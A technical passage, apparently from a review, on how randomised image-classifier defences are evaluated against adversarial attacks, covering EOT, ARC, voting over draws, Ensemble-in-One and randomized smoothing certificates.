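EOT succeeded more clearly against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture before the network classifies it. The defence's designers had tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on pictures the network originally got right. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one by sampling new patterns at every step, and accuracy fell to 0% with changes limited to 0.031. The network put the altered pictures in the attacker's chosen class ten times out of ten. The earlier attack had fitted its changes too closely to the few patterns it used.

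It turns out that many random defences fail even without explicit averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated published EOT attacks on five defences with only one draw per step. They allowed themselves to change the number of steps and the step size, and success rates stayed between 96.1% and 100%. Random resizing fell to 200 gradient computations, where the published attack had used 30,000. (Activation pruning also fell, to 500, but Gao and colleagues ran the code published with the earlier attack, so the same flaw may have helped them.)

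The reason is that PGD with many small steps already does some averaging. In the example above, a pixel whose gradient has the right sign 63% of the time moves the right way on about 63 steps in a hundred and the wrong way on the other 37, so it ends up near the correct edge of the permitted range. Gao and colleagues tested a defence that rotates each picture by a random angle and found that, with 50 gradients in total, ten steps of five draws each worked as well as 50 steps of one draw. This complicates a common test of random defences, because if EOT barely improves on plain PGD, the defence may be resisting both attacks, or plain PGD may already have averaged well enough.

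### Reading a results table

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing because the defence misleads it, not because the network is robust. PGD, which takes many steps, can do anything the one-step FGSM can do, so it should succeed at least as often. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and should do no worse. Raising the limit on how much the attacker can change a picture should raise the success rate. With no limit, the attack should succeed on every picture, since the attacker could replace a cat with a truck. Random guessing within the limit should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. They add that these signs may not appear in every case.

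Some recent results for random networks show these signs. Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, propose a defence called Constrained Trainable Random Weights (CTRW). It multiplies the values entering one layer, usually the first, by random weights that the network draws afresh for each query:

W = μ + σ · δ

Here δ is random noise from a standard bell curve, and μ and σ are learned for each weight. When Ma and colleagues trained the network without constraining σ, it shrank almost to zero, which removed nearly all the randomness. They therefore set a lower bound on the total of σ, chosen so that the gradients from two draws are likely to point in quite different directions. Raising σ to that bound and beyond increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.59% to 69.48%.

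The table compares CTRW and RNA, the network that chooses between normalisation layers at random, with the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 that both papers use as a baseline. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Ordinary network | CTRW | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84% | 83.69% | 84.29% |
| FGSM | 56.70% | 66.49% | 63.10% |
| PGD-20 | 52.16% | 69.48% | 60.69% |
| AutoAttack | 47.69% | 73.56% | 65.61% |
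| CW | 78.46% | 82.93% | 84.45% |
| DeepFool | 0.35% | 82.45% | 76.73% |

In the ordinary network, accuracy falls from FGSM to PGD-20 to AutoAttack, as expected when each attack is stronger than the last. With CTRW, accuracy rises at both steps. With RNA, it falls from FGSM to PGD-20 but is five points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. The DeepFool and CW results in the last two rows are even stranger. DeepFool finds the nearest boundary between classes and changes the picture just enough to cross it, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. The ordinary network misclassifies nearly every picture altered this way, but CTRW loses little more than a point of accuracy. RNA is slightly more accurate on pictures altered by the CW attack than on unaltered ones, which must be chance.

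This can happen because the network draws a new path after the attack has finished. For example, a network might have four paths that fail when one pixel is brightened by more than 4, 5, 6 and 7 levels, with the attack limited to 8 levels. An attack such as DeepFool works on one path and stops as soon as that path fails. If it drew the first path, it would stop just above 4 levels, and the other three paths would still answer correctly. Averaged over all the paths the attack could draw, the network is right on 37.5% of its new draws. An attacker who used the full 8 levels would fool all four paths, so the 37.5% comes from the attack stopping too early.

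AutoAttack has a similar weakness. It stops attacking a picture as soon as one of its attacks produces a wrong answer. A random network may give a wrong answer on one draw and the right one on most others, so AutoAttack can stop working on pictures that it has hardly damaged. More attempts produce more of these lucky successes, and many of them disappear when the network classifies the pictures again.

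PGD always takes all its steps, so there must be a different explanation for why it does worse than FGSM on CTRW. Ma and colleagues describe an attack that draws one set of random weights and uses it for every step. The network then classifies the result with a new draw, so each extra step fits the change to the input more closely to weights that the network will not use again. They also report that accuracy stays within a percentage point of 69% from ten steps of PGD to a hundred. This plateau may only mean that further steps improve the attack on the first set of weights, whereas on an ordinary network it would suggest that the attack had found the best change available.

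AutoAttack has two versions, which Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe in an appendix to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The standard version runs four attacks and is meant for networks that always give the same answer to the same input. The version for random networks runs two gradient attacks, and Habibi's group averages 20 draws at each step. Ma and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both took AutoAttack from TorchAttacks, a public library, but neither group names the version. If they used the standard one, that would easily explain the order of the results. Neither main paper reports an attack with EOT, although Dong and colleagues cite the method.

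Until somebody runs such an attack, the AutoAttack figures for CTRW and RNA should not be compared with those for ordinary networks. The lowest published accuracies are a better guide. They are 65.47% for CTRW, from a five-step version of FGSM that carries part of each gradient over to the next step, and 59.94% for RNA, from PGD-100. Even these are probably too high. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each picture, which can only lower the measured accuracy. An attacker could also set δ to zero in CTRW and use the resulting fixed network as a stand-in, much as Dhillon and Carlini used the unpruned network. The main results for CTRW include no attack of that kind.

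Some of the protection may be real despite the odd order. A change to the input that works on one random draw can fail on the next, and an attacker with a single query would notice that failure. But a white-box test should determine whether some other change within the limit would have worked on most draws, and attacks that don't account for the new draw don't search for one.

### When averaging the loss overstates robustness

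Even EOT may miss such a change, at least when a network chooses among only a few classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied systems that hold several complete networks and pick one at random for each query. With so few networks, an attacker can calculate the average loss exactly, and researchers had assumed that PGD on this average was the right test.

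The trouble is that a high average loss and a high number of fooled networks are different things. Take two paths and the picture of two pixels from earlier, with changes d₁ and d₂ of at most 8 levels. Path A answers correctly while 32 − d₁ + 4d₂ is above zero, and path B while 32 + 4d₁ − d₂ is above zero. The loss on each path is its score with the sign reversed. The average score is 32 + 1.5d₁ + 1.5d₂, so an attacker who follows the average lowers both pixels as far as possible:

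| Change to the two pixels | Score on A | Score on B | Average score | Paths fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 32 | None |
| −8, −8 (attack on the average) | 8 | 8 | 8 | None |
| +8, −8 (attack on A alone) | −8 | 72 | 32 | A |

The attack on the average weakens both paths but fools neither, so a tester would record the picture as fully robust. The attack on A alone does not change the average score, but it fools the network half the time.

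Dbouk and Shanbhag proved the general point for classifiers that add up weighted inputs, as these do. The gradient of the average loss is a weighted mix of the individual gradients. Each step of the attack is therefore the same as a step against an imaginary classifier with that mix as its weights, which may resemble none of the real ones. They also proved that the attack can fail even when all the classifiers answer correctly and a change within the limit would fool at least one.

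Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), counts fooled classifiers directly. At each step it goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. For each, it estimates the nearest boundary between classes and the shortest way across it. It then adds just enough of that direction to the change built so far and rescales the result to the permitted size. It keeps the new change only if the expected accuracy, meaning the total probability of the classifiers that are still right, does not go up. When the classifiers are weighted sums, ARC always finds an adversarial example in the situation where the average attack can fail. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because ARC has to approximate their boundaries with straight lines.

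The main target was a pair of networks. The first has ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples made for the first. The system picks the first about 90% of the time. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 on ImageNet, the robust accuracies were:

| Architecture and data | First network alone | Random pair, average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
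| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The random pair was 10 to 15 points more robust than a single network by the usual test, but three to five points less robust under ARC. A much simpler attack would also have beaten the usual test. If an attacker ignores the second ResNet-20 and runs PGD on the first, the first gets 45.66% right. The pair uses the first network 90% of the time, so even if the second classified every picture correctly, the pair would score only about 0.9 × 45.66 + 0.1 × 100 = 51%, ten points below the figure from attacking the average loss.

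Random starts did not strengthen the attack on the average loss. Starting from a random point raised measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.80%, and keeping the best of ten random starts gave 62.95%. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks, each equally likely to be picked, that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Accuracy was 43.36% under the attack on the average loss and 14.88% under ARC. This should concern designers of random-path networks in particular, because they also look for paths with different weaknesses. The more the paths' gradients differ, the less their average resembles any of them.

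It is less clear how far these results apply to larger designs. ARC visits every classifier at each step, which is feasible with two or three classifiers but not with RNA's million paths. An attacker could run ARC on a sample of paths, but Dbouk and Shanbhag did not test it on networks that share layers.

### A recent defence re-examined

In 2024 the defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" attracted attention because it seemed robust without adversarial training. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them together through one network. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax then rescales these scores and takes the third highest for each class, so that no single layer can determine the answer.

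Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original tests had been adequate. They plotted the loss around a picture and found sharp spikes where a gradient attack would get stuck. Using the same random draw for the whole plot made the surface much smoother, so the spikes came from the randomness. They also applied another group's test for attacks, which retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The original attack found it only 60% of the time.

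They then built a stronger attack in stages. Each row below adds something to the PGD attack in the rows above it, and the limit is 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from a copy that averages the layers' scores without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
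| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The 50-point fall on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the two to four points by which results varied between runs, even though the tests used only 100 pictures. Randomness accounts for only part of the fall. The largest single drop came from removing CrossMax, which is not random, and the first use of EOT lowered accuracy by only about five points. The number of draws did matter in a separate version of the attack, where accuracy kept falling as Zhang and colleagues averaged more draws per step, and levelled off at about 100. They also attacked the pictures that the network first got wrong, since a random network may get the same picture right the next time.

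A bug in the attack caused the first version of this re-evaluation to report even lower accuracies. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output, so the total change could grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, who helped design the defence, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures to disk and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for anyone attacking a random network with a complicated procedure.

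### How papers from 2026 test themselves

RobustBench does not list randomised classifiers, so each research group must choose its own tests. Habibi and colleagues tested their network more thoroughly than most. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that synchronise with their neighbours, and each query starts the oscillators from random positions. They call the method oscillatory predictive learning, because the network first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. It uses no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.81% on clean images and 76.63% under the random version of AutoAttack, with 20 draws per step. The most robust adversarially trained network on RobustBench scored lower, at 75.28%, but against different attacks.

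Several checks gave the expected results. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with ten steps to 76.10% with a hundred, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients did less damage than the white-box attacks. However, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, without any knowledge of the oscillators, lowered accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the result of the attack with full knowledge. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and write that stronger attacks may reduce the figure further. The network was also about as robust with the randomness switched off, scoring 76.81% in a run with slightly different training settings, so the random draw seems to add nothing to its robustness.

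Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, took their idea from the way nerve cells in the brain respond slightly differently each time to the same image. They added noise to one layer's activations, making it strongest in the directions in which attacks had moved those activations. They tested the network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the noise, accuracy was 50% under FGSM, 35% under PGD and 33% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, compared with 16%, 0% and 0% without it.

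The order of those attacks is normal, so this network passes the simplest check. But the attacks came from a standard library, and the paper does not mention averaging over draws. Noisy gradients seem to account for part of the gain, since stronger noise helped against medium and strong gradient attacks, but weaker noise could do better against the attack that uses no gradients. Preble and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. Shaped noise did better against strong attacks than an existing defence that adds plain noise to the picture, but plain noise generally did better against weak and medium attacks. Adversarial training was more effective than shaped noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.1, compared with 57%.

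### What defenders can answer

Defenders can fairly object that HRS, the network with up to 900 paths, differs from the defences that critics have broken. It has no base network that an attacker could use as a stand-in. Its designers, Wang and colleagues, also tested it with EOT, which accounts for the randomness, and this hardly raised the attack's success rate.

Their tests leave other explanations open, though. Their PGD steps appear to have been larger than the permitted range, in which case each step would erase the effect of all earlier ones. The attack would lose the averaging that small steps provide, and EOT would have to rely on the ten draws of its final step. Ten is also few compared with "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", where more draws kept helping up to about a hundred. More draws brought no gain in the pilot test, but they might with smaller steps.

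Wang and colleagues count it as a strength of HRS that the average of its gradients may be a bad direction for attacking any path. According to the work on ARC, however, an attack on the average loss can miss changes that fool many paths in this same situation. The property could therefore make HRS hard to attack or make EOT a poor test of it, and more averaging cannot show which. An attack that counts how many of a sample of the 900 paths are fooled could, but ARC appeared three years after HRS and so was not available when HRS was published.

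Ma and colleagues repeated their evaluation of CTRW several times and found that accuracy under PGD-20 varied by only about 0.3 points. This rules out a lucky run but does not show that the attack was strong, since a weak attack on 10,000 images will also give nearly the same result every time.

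## The case for a stable answer: one fixed path, or a vote over many

If much of the protection measured for random networks is due to weak attacks in the tests, a designer may prefer a network that gives the same answer every time. The designer can use random paths only in training and then deploy a single fixed path, or have the network draw many paths for each picture and combine their answers. With enough draws, the combined answer is almost predictable.

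### Random paths in training only

Cai, Ning and colleagues (2023) chose a fixed path in *Ensemble-in-One*. They built on work with ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are combined. An earlier method, DVERGE, makes ensembles more robust by training each network on the weaknesses of the others, but training eight small networks this way took 49.3 hours. Cai and colleagues wanted the same effect from the paths of a single network.

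They start from an ordinary network such as ResNet-20, which has 19 convolution layers on its main route. Each of these layers gets a second copy with different weights, and a switch picks one of the two at random. This gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 paths. Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random path for each batch of unaltered pictures and train it in the ordinary way, until the copies work together.
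2. Draw three different paths, and pick one layer at random.
3. Take two training pictures, such as a cat and a truck. For each path, alter the cat slightly so that the path's output at the chosen layer resembles its output for the truck.
4. Train each path to answer "cat" on the pictures made for the other two paths.
5. Add up the gradients from all three paths, update the weights once, and return to step 2.

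The changes in step 3 can be up to 0.07, or about 18 levels, and PGD finds them in ten iterations. Drawing more than three paths at a time makes the final network more robust but lowers clean accuracy, and training time grows with the square of the number of paths.

After training, Cai and colleagues set every switch at random, keep the resulting path and delete everything else. They usually train this path for another five passes through the unaltered pictures, because each path has had little training of its own. The deployed network is as small and fast as the original ResNet-20. The choice of path matters little, since robust accuracy varied by only about half a point across eight extracted paths.

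The 2021 preprint of *Ensemble-in-One* also considers deploying the whole random network, noting that random paths might help against white-box attacks but that accuracy fluctuated by one to two percentage points. The 2023 paper adds that randomness at inference requires more computation per answer and that attackers can partly get around it with EOT. Defences that average several runs do require more computation. A network that draws one path per query needs more memory than a fixed path but no more computation, so the fluctuation and EOT are the better reasons for removing the randomness.

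### Where the robustness comes from

Cai and colleagues tested the parts of their method by adding them one at a time. The attacks were black-box, with a limit of 0.031:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 0% |
| One network, on altered pictures made for itself | 84.7% | 69.8% |
| Random paths, each on altered pictures made for itself | 87.3% | 70.3% |
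| Random paths, each on altered pictures made for other paths | 88.3% | 75.4% |

The test used 30 altered versions of each picture, made on three other networks, and counted the picture as correct only if the network got all 30 right.

Random paths helped in training, but most of the robustness came from training on altered pictures, which needs no alternative layers. Adding random paths mainly recovered clean accuracy. Cai and colleagues think switching paths stops the network from fitting the altered pictures too closely, much as dropout does. Learning from the other paths then added 5.1 points of robust accuracy and one point of clean accuracy.

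Training took 10.9 hours, compared with 4.2 hours for adversarial training and half an hour for ordinary training, but the network had a better balance of clean accuracy and resistance to transferred attacks. On CIFAR-100, the extracted path reached 65.5% clean accuracy and 51.7% under transferred attacks at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 61.6% and 49.7%.

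### What a white-box attacker can do to the fixed path

An attacker who has the weights of a fixed path can compute its exact gradient, without averaging over draws or looking for a stand-in. The 2023 paper only plots the white-box results, but the preprint gives numbers for one extracted path:

| Limit | Transferred attacks | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| 0.01 | 84.0% | 52.4% |
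| 0.02 | 75.3% | 18.0% |
| 0.03 | 64.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.04 | 52.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 38.9% | 0% |

(The two columns use different samples of test pictures, so the clean accuracies differ slightly.)

At a perturbation size of 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255, the white-box attack reduces accuracy to almost zero. In experiments by Dbouk and Shanbhag, an adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 45.66% accuracy at 8/255. The final version of Ensemble-in-One may do somewhat better than the preprint. In the preprint, the extracted path was trained for 40 more passes over unaltered pictures, which may have reduced its robustness, and its accuracy under transferred attacks was also lower than in the 2023 paper. But the final version would probably not close a gap of 42 points.

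The training did make the weights more robust to very small changes. At 0.01, or two to three levels, the path kept 52.4% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary network. DVERGE ensembles of five and eight networks kept 48.9% and 57.9%, so a single path performed about as well as ensembles that need several times the computation.

Cai and colleagues reasonably focus on transferred attacks, which are built on a stand-in network, because real attackers seldom have the target's weights. But in experiments by Mądry and colleagues, attacks did far more damage when the stand-in was trained in the same way as the target than when it was trained ordinarily. An attacker who knows how Ensemble-in-One works could use the same method to train a closer stand-in than the three used in the tests.

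Cai and colleagues tried adding adversarial training but found no improvement over DVERGE with adversarial training. They suggest that a network that has to resist direct attacks has less capacity left for making its paths differ.

### Newer fixed networks

A more recent design, *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025), gets much better white-box results from a fixed network, though it was designed to produce robust networks of many sizes for different devices without training each one separately. It trains one large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones, which share weights but differ in the number and width of their layers.

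The largest network first undergoes adversarial training and then acts as a teacher for the smaller ones. Training smaller networks drawn at random from the whole range left even the most accurate one about 13 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on its own. Starting with the larger networks and allowing more kinds of variation in stages gave better results. A search then picks a good network for each device.

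The network chosen for CIFAR-10 had 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on its own reached 84.7% and 52.6%. For 50 devices, training the shared network took about a sixtieth of the computation needed to train each network separately.

A fixed network taken from a very large family can therefore match ordinary adversarial training against a white-box attack. But its robustness probably comes from the adversarial training, and the random drawing mainly saves training time. The failure of plain random sampling also suggests a risk for random-path networks, because weights shared by too many different networks may not work well in any of them.

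*Faults That Fortify* (2026) also limits randomness to training. It runs the graphics processor below its normal voltage, so the hardware introduces random errors without extra computation. The finished network runs without these errors and always gives the same answer to the same input.

### How a vote changes accuracy

Suppose a network votes over several draws, each of which classifies a picture correctly with probability *q*. With an odd number of draws *n*, the probability that more than half are correct is:

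P = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* draws are correct. The vote makes a likely answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong:

| Draws | Picture right on 70% of draws | Picture right on 40% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 7% |

Eleven draws take 11 times the computation of one, unless the paths can reuse each other's results. (With more than two classes, the right one can also win with less than half of the votes, so these figures are slightly pessimistic.)

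The vote usually helps on unaltered pictures, because a good network gets most of them right on most draws. Under attack, it helps only if the attacker's change fools fewer than half of the draws. A change that fools 30% of the draws succeeds only 8% of the time against a majority vote over 11 draws, but one that fools 60% succeeds 75% of the time.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured both effects on purification defences. In these, an image-generating model cleans each picture in many small random steps before an ordinary classifier sees it. The table compares one draw with the average of 50 on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a white-box attack at 8/255:

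| Type of purification | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 50 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete diffusion | 85.69% | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Continuous diffusion | 89.00% | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Energy-based | 72.16% | 85.69% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

More draws raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy for all three. But under a weaker attack that only approximates the gradient, more draws also raised robust accuracy, from 70.98% to 76.47% for discrete diffusion. The vote calculation predicts this, since under a weak attack a single draw still has a better than one-half chance of classifying most pictures correctly. A designer who tests a vote only with weak attacks could wrongly conclude that voting makes the network more robust.

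Averaging also made the results steadier. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, the standard deviation of robust accuracy fell from 5.4 points with one draw to 1.7 with 50 draws.

These defences randomise how the picture is cleaned, and there is less evidence about votes over network paths. The Ensemble-in-One preprint reports one small test in which three extracted paths answered together. Clean accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.3%, and accuracy under white-box attacks limited to 0.01 rose from 51.9% to 61.5%. The attacker had to find one change that fooled the three paths together, and the network needed three times the computation. Against transferred attacks at 0.03, the gain was under two percentage points. Cai and colleagues attribute the limited benefit of extra paths to the weights the paths share, which give them similar weaknesses.

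A vote over many draws also removes most of the attacker's uncertainty. The answer for a given picture becomes almost certain, so EOT targets nearly the same classifier that will label the picture. Any remaining robustness has to come from the combined classifier itself. Losing the randomness may not matter much, since there are proofs for some kinds of random classifier that a deterministic one can do at least as well.

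### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, designed a network for averaging from the start. They add random noise before every convolution layer, both in training and in use. The network processes each picture *n* times with fresh noise, adds up the probabilities it gives to each class, and returns the class with the highest total:

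p = Σⱼ f(w, εⱼ, x), for j from 1 to n

Here *w* is the set of weights and εⱼ is the noise in run *j*. Since the noise can take infinitely many values, one set of weights gives an unlimited number of slightly different classifiers.

The noise has to be present during training. When Liu and colleagues added it only afterwards, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell to about 20%. They also explain why training on one noisy run at a time is enough, although the finished network averages many. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. If two runs give that class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The average probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. The loss of the average is never higher than the average loss, so training that lowers the losses of single runs also limits the loss of the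 combined answer.

Part of the benefit may come from the trained weights. Liu and colleagues show that training with a little noise acts roughly like penalising a loss that changes sharply with the input, so a network trained this way should be somewhat harder to attack even when it runs without noise. In their tests, however, switching off the noise after training lowered accuracy under weaker attacks.

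Random Self-Ensemble had an accuracy of 86.06% under a moderate-strength version of the CW attack that accounts for the noise, compared with 8.93% without the defence. At the highest strength in the same comparison, the figures were 34.75% and 2.19%. As in the tests of CTRW, some of the changes that CW found may have been too small to survive new noise. Adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than Random Self-Ensemble, but took about ten times as long.

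Clean accuracy stopped improving at about ten runs. Under weak attacks, 50 runs gave about eight points more accuracy than one run, but under the strongest attacks one run did better. Liu and colleagues suspected that a strong attack fools most of the noisy versions, so a single run is more likely to be correct than the group. The 40% column of the vote table shows this case.

### Randomized smoothing

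Averaging does not by itself give any guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for a particular kind of vote. In randomized smoothing, the network votes over many noisy copies of the picture, and the noise on each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. No change smaller than *R* can alter the winning class, where:

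R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the share of all possible noisy copies that get the most common class, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 84% to 16% gives a radius of R = 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5, and a vote of 97.7% to 2.3% gives a radius of 1.

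This radius limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would allow a change of 255 levels to one pixel or 8 levels to each of a thousand pixels. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, and changing every one by 4/255 gives a total of about 6.1. A certificate for a radius of 0.5 therefore covers a much smaller total change than the per-pixel limit used in most tests of random paths allows.

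### Why the guarantee does not extend to random paths

The proof depends on the overlap between noisy copies of the original picture and noisy copies of the altered one. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, most of these copies could have come from either picture. The classifier gives the same noisy copy the same answer whichever picture it came from, so how often it gives each answer cannot differ much between the two sets.

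Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case for two classes. If a share p_A of the first cloud gets the class "cat", then after a change of size *d* the share is still at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. With p_A = 84% and σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.25 can lower the share to as little as 69%, and one of size 0.5 to as little as 50%. With a larger change, "cat" may lose the vote. These limits hold for any classifier.

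Choosing a path at random creates no such overlap. Each path receives exactly the original picture or exactly the altered one, and its output for the original does not limit its output for the altered picture. All eight paths of a small network might classify the original as "cat" and the altered picture as "dog". A unanimous vote over paths is therefore no evidence that a nearby picture would get the same label.

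The theorem allows the classifier to be random, so a designer could add noise to a picture, send each noisy copy down a random path, and get a valid guarantee for the combined vote. But the guarantee would come from the noise on the picture, so it would also hold for a single fixed path. Random paths would enlarge the radius only if they made the classifier more consistent on noisy pictures.

### What the guarantee costs

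The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample and allows for error. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to find the likely winner and another 100,000 to estimate its share. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all the copies agree, a small sample can support only a small radius. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous copies give a radius of 1.5σ, and 100,000 give about 3.8σ.

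Predicting a class without a certificate takes far less time. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker could exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie, so that the network often gives no answer.

Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the network with the least noise had a clean accuracy of 67%, and it was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of pictures. Certifying a radius of 3 took four times as much noise. Clean accuracy then fell to 44%, and the network was correct and certified at the larger radius on only 12% of pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the same two problems, heavy sampling and the need to train with noise, which lowers clean accuracy.

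According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet test at 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a GPU. To reduce the sampling, the paper trains a second network to predict the vote's outcome, and calibrates the predictions once so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the expensive certificate with a cheap test on a single noisy copy. They use a set of unlabelled pictures to decide how strict the test must be. The table shows their results on ImageNet at a small radius of 0.14:

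| Method | Runs per picture | Pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56.11% |
| Cheap test, then full certificate if it fails | 829 | 72.35% |

The 51-run test gives a weaker guarantee than full smoothing, whose guarantee applies to each picture, with a small chance of error from sampling. The test only ensures that, on average, at most 5% of future pictures will pass it after an attack has changed their class. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but it is little help to somebody who needs to rely on one particular answer. Fifty of the 51 runs go into the vote that chooses the class, so the stable answer still takes about 50 times as much computation as a single draw.

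## How much of an attack carries over from one path to another

A fixed path has no randomness and a vote over many draws has very little, so the case for drawing a new path at every query depends on how much protection the random draw adds. If a change to the input that was crafted on some paths works almost as well on the next path drawn, the draw adds little. Critics and defenders disagree about how much of an attack carries over and whether the part that doesn't should count as robustness.

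### A simple model of what paths share

The model in this section is an illustration and does not describe any real network. It measures the similarity of two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that every path's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part *s* that all paths share and a part *u* that belongs to one path alone:

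gᵢ = s + uᵢ

The path-specific parts are independent of each other and average to zero. Independent directions are almost exactly at right angles when there are thousands of input values. (Two random directions for a CIFAR-10 picture typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.) The similarity between two paths, ρ, therefore comes only from the shared part:

ρ = cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = |s|²

When an attacker averages the gradients from *n* draws, the shared part stays as it is and the path-specific parts partly cancel. Their average has a squared length of (1 − ρ)/*n*, so the attacker's direction matches the shared part with a similarity of:

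√ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

But a newly drawn path will classify the picture, and that path has a specific part of its own. Its gradient has a similarity of only √ρ to the shared part. The similarity between the attacker's direction and the new path is the product of the two:

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Draws averaged | Similarity to the shared part | Similarity to a new path |
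|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.32 |

More computation helps the attacker a good deal at first. Using ten draws instead of one more than doubles the similarity to a new path, but the next 90 draws add only 0.07, and no number of draws can raise it above √ρ, or 0.32. Choosing a different direction would not help either, because the path-specific parts average to zero in every direction. An attacker can exceed this limit only by learning something about the draw.

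An attacker needs about 40 draws to get within 10% of the ceiling when ρ is 0.1, and about 420 when ρ is 0.01. The number of paths matters only when it is small, because the attacker can then average over every path, including the one the network will draw. With eight paths and ρ = 0.1, the average of all eight has a similarity of 0.46 to each. With 900 paths, the similarity falls back to 0.32.

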